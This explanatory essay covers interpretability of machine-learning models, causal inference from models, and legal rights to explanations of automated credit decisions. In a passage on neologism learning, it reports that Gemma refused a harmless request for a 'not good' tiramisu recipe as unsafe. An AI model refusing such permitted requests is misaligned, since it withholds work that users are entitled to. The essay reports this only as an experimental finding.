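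| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening Black's king position. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally regard as a bad trade, and still have the better game.

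The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The researchers compared the early checkpoint they taught with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no similar comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved because seeing a dozen surprising solutions encouraged them to consider stranger moves, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway.

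The researchers also struggled to put the concepts into words. They described the one behind the queen sacrifice as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but said it wasn't clear what its examples had in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned the concept without anyone being able to define it.

### New words for a model's concepts

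Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts, because a familiar name encourages people to assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs. For example, OpenAI researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would remind people that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. A long paragraph could also describe a machine's concept, but a single word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is combined with "boat" in "houseboat".

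The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary to represent a concept. Researchers collect pairs of answers, one that fits the concept and one that doesn't, and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt.

They first used this to teach human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. When asked repeatedly for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. It had only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 attempts, whereas random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance after ten. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

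A third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". Gemma refused a request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, saying the recipe might be unsafe. The refusal fits the finding that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

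The new word makes the concept usable, but a person still has to work out its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes prompting the model for a definition. The researchers trained one new word to produce wrong answers, starting from the numbers that represent the word "single". When they prompted the model to describe the kind of response the new word called for, its output described such responses as incorrect. Not every question produced a useful description, so they used several and had a second model summarise the replies. Such a definition could be wrong, like any account a model gives of itself, but people can check it by replacing the new word in a prompt with the definition and seeing whether the answers change in the same way.

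## Do a model's predictions reveal causes in the world?

Applicant A's time in the job is part of the reason the scorer gives A a 2, but even a perfect account of the scorer can't show whether time in a job makes people repay their loans. People often confuse the two claims because a phrase like "job tenure matters" can mean either one.

### Direct and total effects

Even the effect on the score depends partly on how the world works. Suppose pay rises with experience, so that an applicant's income score equals their job score plus a personal amount. A has an income of 2 and a job score of 1, so A's personal amount is 1. There are then two ways to set A's job score to 0:

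- **Hold income at 2.** The score is 2 + 0 - 1 = 1, so it falls by 1. This is the direct effect.
- **Let income respond.** Income drops to 0 + 1 = 1 and the score is 1 + 0 - 1 = 0, so it falls by 2. This is the total effect.

A clerk who mistyped A's job score would cause the first drop. The second drop would be more realistic if A changed employers and started again at the bottom.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that Shapley values which ignore the links between inputs can reflect only direct effects. In their alternative, setting one input also changes the inputs it affects. If an applicant starts with a job score and personal amount of 0, setting job to 1 first raises both income and the score to 1. Setting job to 1 after income is already 2 raises the score from 1 to 2. Job's average credit is therefore 1, compared with its earlier Shapley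 value of 0.5. Half of that credit is direct and half comes through income.

This calculation requires knowing which input affects which. Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures that could produce the same data about two inputs but require different explanations. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the structure from data, which requires further assumptions. Heskes and colleagues also report an opposing view, from Janzing and colleagues in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). On this view, an explanation of the program should ignore causal links between inputs in the world, because typing in a different job score, as the clerk did, doesn't change the income on the form.

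All of these numbers describe the score, and none of them says what job tenure does to repayment.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A project from the mid-1990s shows that overlooking this can be dangerous in hospitals. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an 86 per cent chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

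A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that more of them survived. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The rule correctly predicted what would happen to patients who got the usual care, but the project's aim was to use such predictions to decide who got that care. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 30 per cent would die if sent home, and 11 per cent of other patients die. The hospital's records contain only the 5 and 11 per cent figures, so a model trained on them would rank patients with asthma among the safest to send home.

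The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, perhaps by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

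Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, including logistic regression and random forests. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project hadn't noticed.

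The readable model showed how much asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not why, because it had no input for how intensively the hospital had treated each patient. People needed medical knowledge to see that the rule was dangerous, and knowledge of hospital practice to explain it. Someone without either could have read the same graph as evidence that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Experts can only guess at the causes of some patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment also explained the results for lung disease and chest pain, but they didn't test this. The predicted risk also jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people had retired, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently or because of a quirk in the model. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such curves as causal. An expert can redraw the asthma graph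 so that asthma raises the risk, but there is little data for deciding by how much, since hospitals rarely sent asthma patients home.

### Three levels of causal question

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, explain why more records of the same kind would not have helped. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three levels:

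| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | How often do people with long job tenure repay? |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | How many people would repay if a policy gave them long tenure? |
| Counterfactual | P(y if x, given that x' and y' happened) | Would this borrower, who lost a job and defaulted, have repaid if they had kept it? |

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers had long job tenure and all repaid, while the other half had short tenure and all defaulted. Tenure may have caused the repayment, in which case giving everyone long tenure would make everyone repay. Alternatively, half the borrowers may be careful people, and being careful may lead them both to keep their jobs and to repay their loans. Giving everyone long tenure would then leave repayment at 50 per cent. The records are identical in both cases, and so is any scorer trained on them, so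 the bank could not determine which case it is in by examining the scorer.

Researchers could answer the question about the policy by assigning tenure at random in an experiment, but they might still be unable to answer the one about the individual borrower. Suppose half the people in each group repay. Tenure may make no difference to anyone, or half of people may repay only with long tenure and the other half only with short tenure. If a borrower with short tenure defaulted, long tenure would not have helped in the first case but certainly would have in the second.

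Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. They describe a system with a structural causal model, which has a rule for how each variable depends on the others and probabilities for factors outside the system. For almost every such model, another model gives the same answers at one level and different answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as a model in which the outcome simply copies the cause, where experiments settle the counterfactuals too.

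This is also why the scorer is so much easier to explain than repayment. We have a complete formula for the score, so we can answer questions about it at all three levels by redoing the sum with different numbers, but nobody has such a formula for whether a borrower will repay.

### Experiments and assumptions

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal knowledge impossible. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note, lists what each level requires. Researchers can estimate the effects of interventions from randomised trials, or calculate them from observations and a diagram of what affects what. Counterfactuals require the structural equations or some of their properties.

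Suppose the bank can measure how careful people are, and half of them are careful. Among careful people, 80 per cent have long tenure and 90 per cent repay, whatever their tenure. Among the others, 20 per cent have long tenure and 50 per cent repay. Overall, 82 per cent of people with long tenure repay and 58 per cent of people with short tenure, although tenure has no effect. If carefulness is the only thing that influences both tenure and repayment, the bank can calculate the effect of a policy by comparing equally careful people and then averaging:

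P(repay given do(long)) = Σ P(repay given long, c) · P(c)

where the sum runs over the levels of carefulness c. This gives 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 70 per cent, and the calculation for short tenure gives the same figure. The apparent advantage of 24 percentage points disappears.

The answer depends on the assumption that nothing else influences both, which the bank's records can't confirm. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, say that causal inference always needs assumptions beyond those required to study associations. The method also needs comparable people in both groups. There were probably too few pneumonia patients with asthma at home for such a comparison, and a trial that sent some home at random would be unethical.

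### Agents that cope with change

Some AI systems need causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if an agent makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 1 when a borrower defaults, so lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above one half. To find r, the share of people who would repay if everyone had long tenure, we tell the lender that everyone will have long tenure with probability p, and that otherwise everyone will default. The chance of repayment is then p·r, so a lender who always decides correctly stops lending when p falls below 1/(2r). If the lender stops when p falls below 0.625,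 r is 0.8. Repeating this with other changes reveals every causal relation among the variables that affect the lender's gains.

The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed, and decides well after every change to any variable, including random mixtures of changes.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine how good the decision was. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition.
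- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.

Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, but not every one. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. They assume that the agent sees the environment's full state, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time. The researchers ask the agent to choose between two goals for ten pushes: at most k openings, or more than k. A competent agent switches to "at most" when k reaches 7, which reveals the probability. For an outcome with probability p, the error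 in the recovered value is at most

√(2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.084 for 51 steps and 0.042 for 201. In a small simulation with 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as they learned to handle longer ones.

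This second result involves less causal knowledge. An agent that cares only about its next step needs no model of the environment. Even an agent that plans far ahead may not know which of two simultaneous variables, such as income and job, affects the other. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that do well only on average and sometimes choose at random. It also proves that counterfactuals generally cannot be determined, even if the agent's decisions are perfect.

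These theorems don't contradict the causal hierarchy, because information about the best decision after every intervention is itself information about interventions. The theorems don't cover the bank's scorer or the pneumonia networks, which only had to predict well on records like their training data. A model can do that without containing information about what would happen if hospitals changed their treatment.

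If an agent meets the conditions, researchers could in principle learn about causes in the world by questioning it, without examining its parameters. Richens and Everitt see this as a way to gain understanding from systems that now offer only competence. But it is hard to know whether an agent meets them. To check that a medical AI would decide well after any change in treatment, someone would need to know the results of those changes, which is much of what they hoped to learn from it. The theorems also show only that the agent's decisions contain this causal information. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that the agent uses the information to plan, so they can't explain any particular decision.

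### Finding hidden causes in raw data

In most of these examples, someone has already chosen the variables. Causal representation learning is the attempt to find variables, and the causal links between them, in raw data such as images. This is difficult because different sets of variables can describe the same data. If a bank had only application letters, a program might recover job and personal amount instead of job and income. Job and personal amount are independent, so the program's diagram would have no arrow from job to income.

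An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If someone sets people's incomes without regard to their jobs, income no longer depends on job, but income minus job, which the rival description treats as the personal amount, now depends on job. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves how many such experiments are enough when the interventions are perfect, meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes. With two hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, barring coincidences. With more variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The method doesn't require information about which variable each experiment changed, but it does require the number of variables, and the raw data must determine their values exactly.

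Under these conditions, a program can recover the variables and the diagram, but not the variables' order, scale or names.

In practice the methods are fragile. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and other sensors. They controlled five settings, the hidden causes that the methods had to find. None of the methods recovered them consistently. One method's variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because real images contain noise. Another couldn't recover the filters' angles even with additional data from a sensor that measured them almost directly. An ordinary network trained on labelled examples could read off all five settings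 from the images, so the images did contain the necessary information.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also found that the methods struggled in realistic simulated scenes of people, robots and traffic. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports some success on simpler images, recovering the exact causal diagram for four hidden variables from pictures of balls and a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels.

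The experiments the theory requires are often unavailable as well. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that most guarantees assume an intervention on every hidden variable. Biologists can rarely afford to alter every gene in a cell, and sometimes they lack the technical means, so their datasets usually cover only a small share of the genes.

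## Who needs which explanation, and what does the law require?

A scientist who studies loan repayment needs evidence from outside the model, but most people who ask for an explanation want something narrower. Suppose the bank now approves only scores above 2.5, so it turns down applicant A, who scored 2. A wants to know why, and so might the loan officer who signed the rejection letter, the engineer who maintains the scorer and the regulator who inspects the bank, but one answer wouldn't satisfy them all.

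### Matching people to questions

Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts such people by what they have to do. The list of roles comes from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), who also used a loan-scoring system as their example:

- **Operators** type in applicants' details and read off the result.
- **Executors** use the result to decide on the loan.
- **Decision-subjects** are the applicants.
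- **Data-subjects** are the past borrowers whose records trained the model.
- **Creators** build and maintain the system.
- **Examiners** check that it is safe and lawful.

Zednik then connects these roles with David Marr's three levels of analysis, which lead to four kinds of question. "What" questions concern which output the system gives for which input. "Why" questions concern what the inputs and outputs stand for, and which regularity in the world the system has picked up. "How" questions concern the steps between input and output, and "where" questions concern the parts that carry them out.

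A bank teller mainly needs to know what the system does, for example that it expects dates of birth to start with the year. A loan officer has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. Applicants and examiners also ask why the system produced its output, because they care about a low income or a foreign birthplace rather than the variables that represent them. Engineers need to know how and where the system turns the input into the output, because they have to change something in between.

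Scientists and safety teams aren't on Zednik's list, but we can add them and match everyone to the four requests:

| Who asks | What they want to do | Zednik's question | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Correct a mistake, contest the decision or apply again | Why | What drove this score |
| Engineer | Repair a fault without causing another | How, where | What the model computes, and sometimes how training produced it |
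| Auditor | Find out whether the model discriminates | Why | Whether a concept such as birthplace affects the scores |
| Scientist | Learn something about borrowers | Why | A causal statement in human concepts, plus evidence from outside the model |
| Safety team | Predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested | How | What the model computes, and which concepts drive its behaviour |

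The boundaries are looser than they appear in the table. If a teller typed A's date of birth in the wrong format, A needs the answer that Zednik assigns to operators. An auditor who has a list of influential inputs still has to change the inputs and rerun the model, because a lender can design a model so that the list looks innocent.

Zednik thinks that European law gives applicants answers only to "why" questions, and that this is reasonable because applicants own their personal data but the company owns the data structures and calculations. Europe's highest court has since had to decide how much of the calculation a company must explain.

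### A refusal over €10 a month

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

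The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK, but the firm said that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit.

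An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged this decision in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that CK should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

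The Court of Justice took a different view of what would help CK. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to someone's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a company might comply by giving a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

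The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their view, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. If the Austrian court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company therefore also had to explain why.

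A company can't avoid this by calling its model a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant gets to see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores the expert wanted. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

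This is mainly a request to know what drove one prediction, and partly a request to know what the model computes. For applicant A, the bank would have to say that it used income and time in the current job, that more of either raises the score, and that A fell short of the cut-off. It could add that just over half a point more on either would have been enough, preferably giving the amount in pounds and years. The scorer's formula isn't complex, but A couldn't do much with it without knowing how the bank turns a salary into an income score.

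The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. A bank can easily meet that standard with a readable model, as Rudin recommends. The standard is harder to meet by fitting a simple formula to the outputs of a large network, because the formula may differ from what the network did.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of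 the decision.

The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including systems that assess creditworthiness. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it adds most when a person made the final decision and the GDPR right therefore doesn't apply.

If a loan officer turned A down after seeing the score, the bank would have to say that a scorer rated A at 2, whether the officer could overrule it, and that income and time in the job were the main elements. The request is again about one decision, but part of the answer is about how the bank uses the model, which none of the four requests covers.

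It is less clear when A could use this right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and an amending law, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed neither the article nor that date. However, Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amending law postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Amendments to the EU AI Act* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses with the later date. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, it is probably of little use until the rules that define "high-risk" apply.

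Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already in use before that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. On a plain reading, a private bank that does not significantly change its scorer's design might never owe A an explanation under Article 86.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) explains that a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

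The reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it isn't enough to cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

A's letter could therefore list only "income" and "length of employment", without saying how far short A fell or what would have changed the decision. This requirement concerns what drove one prediction, but it demands much less than the European version.

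Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary, allows a lender to look for the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified. Alternatively, the lender can use the average of all applicants. Suppose people who just qualified average 2.2 on income and 1.4 on job, while all applicants average 2.5 and 0.8:

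| Compared with | A's shortfall on income | A's shortfall on job |
|---|---|---|
| People who just qualified | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All applicants | 0.5 | None |

A's main reason is time in the job under one permitted method and income under the other. Both are true because the methods make different comparisons, as attributions with different baselines do. If A wants to qualify next time, a comparison with people who only just qualified is probably more useful.

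A lender can't pick a reason merely because it appears on a standard form. Regulation B's Appendix C, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would name a factor it didn't use.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to explain what this meant for AI. In 2022 it confirmed that lenders with complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons. A note on the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* went further, stating that lenders could not use technology for which they couldn't give accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), a second CFPB circular, addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in the sample forms.

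The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law group that advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It also planned to cut its enforcement to what the law required, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

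Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular, 2026-03, with much the same message as the 2022 one. The number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so the bank still has to give specific and accurate reasons to A, however complex its model. It is now less certain that the CFPB would act if the bank didn't give them.

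None of these European or American rules requires the bank to tell A how training produced the scorer's weights. If faulty records made the weight on time in the job too high, A would learn that time in the job counted, but not that bad data had inflated its weight.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

These rights assume that people can use the explanations they get. Most experiments have instead studied people in the loan officer's position, who see a model's prediction and decide whether to follow it.

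*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people. In most of the experiments, participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the weights of a linear model, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So a loan officer who can recite the scorer's formula might still miss an applicant for whom it works badly.

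Explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied tasks on which people and an AI system were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

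Language models raise the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, probably because these gave them something to check.

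Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. Earlier studies often found no benefit, perhaps because people have little reason to look at an explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem is to solve.

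The form of an explanation can also affect how well people learn to make decisions themselves. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' decision-making skills more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did.

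So a bank shouldn't expect its officers to catch more errors just because the screen shows a reason for each score. It would do better to show something they can check quickly, such as the income figure next to the payslip it came from. The experiments provide much less evidence about A, who already doubts the decision and wants grounds for challenging it.

### Could testing do the job instead?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people seldom want to understand a model for its own sake. They want it for some further purpose, and there are usually more direct ways to achieve that purpose:

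- **Justifying the use of a model.** A good record on suitable tests can justify relying on it, even if nobody knows how it works.
- **Preventing discrimination.** Bias often comes from the training data and from how people use the results, so one can compare outcomes between groups and collect better data.
- **Settling a disagreement between a model and an expert.** More evidence about the case may show which of them is right.

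All three would work for the bank. It can compare the scorer's predictions with later repayments, check whether equally reliable groups get equal scores, and ask for A's record with another lender if the loan officer disagrees with the refusal. The experiments on over-reliance strengthen Krishnan's case, because an explanation that makes officers accept bad scores is worse than a good test.

The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to contest a decision. If the scorer is right about 95 per cent of applicants, A still doesn't know whether they are among the other 5 per cent. CK's problem was that the score she received didn't match the refusal, and no accuracy figure would have explained that. More evidence might settle such a dispute, but the applicant first has to know which evidence is relevant. Zednik similarly argues that other sceptics overlook how many different people need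 explanations, and for how many reasons.

Testing can also miss faults that nobody has thought of. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken in sunshine and those of enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It would have passed a test on more photographs from the same days. Testing would have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to use photographs taken in other weather, whereas a map of the pixels that mattered would have highlighted the clouds.

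The pneumonia models are a real example, since more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the misleading pattern for asthma. The remedy was better data about treatment, as Krishnan could point out, but the researchers only learned they needed it by reading a rule about asthma that doctors would have found implausible.
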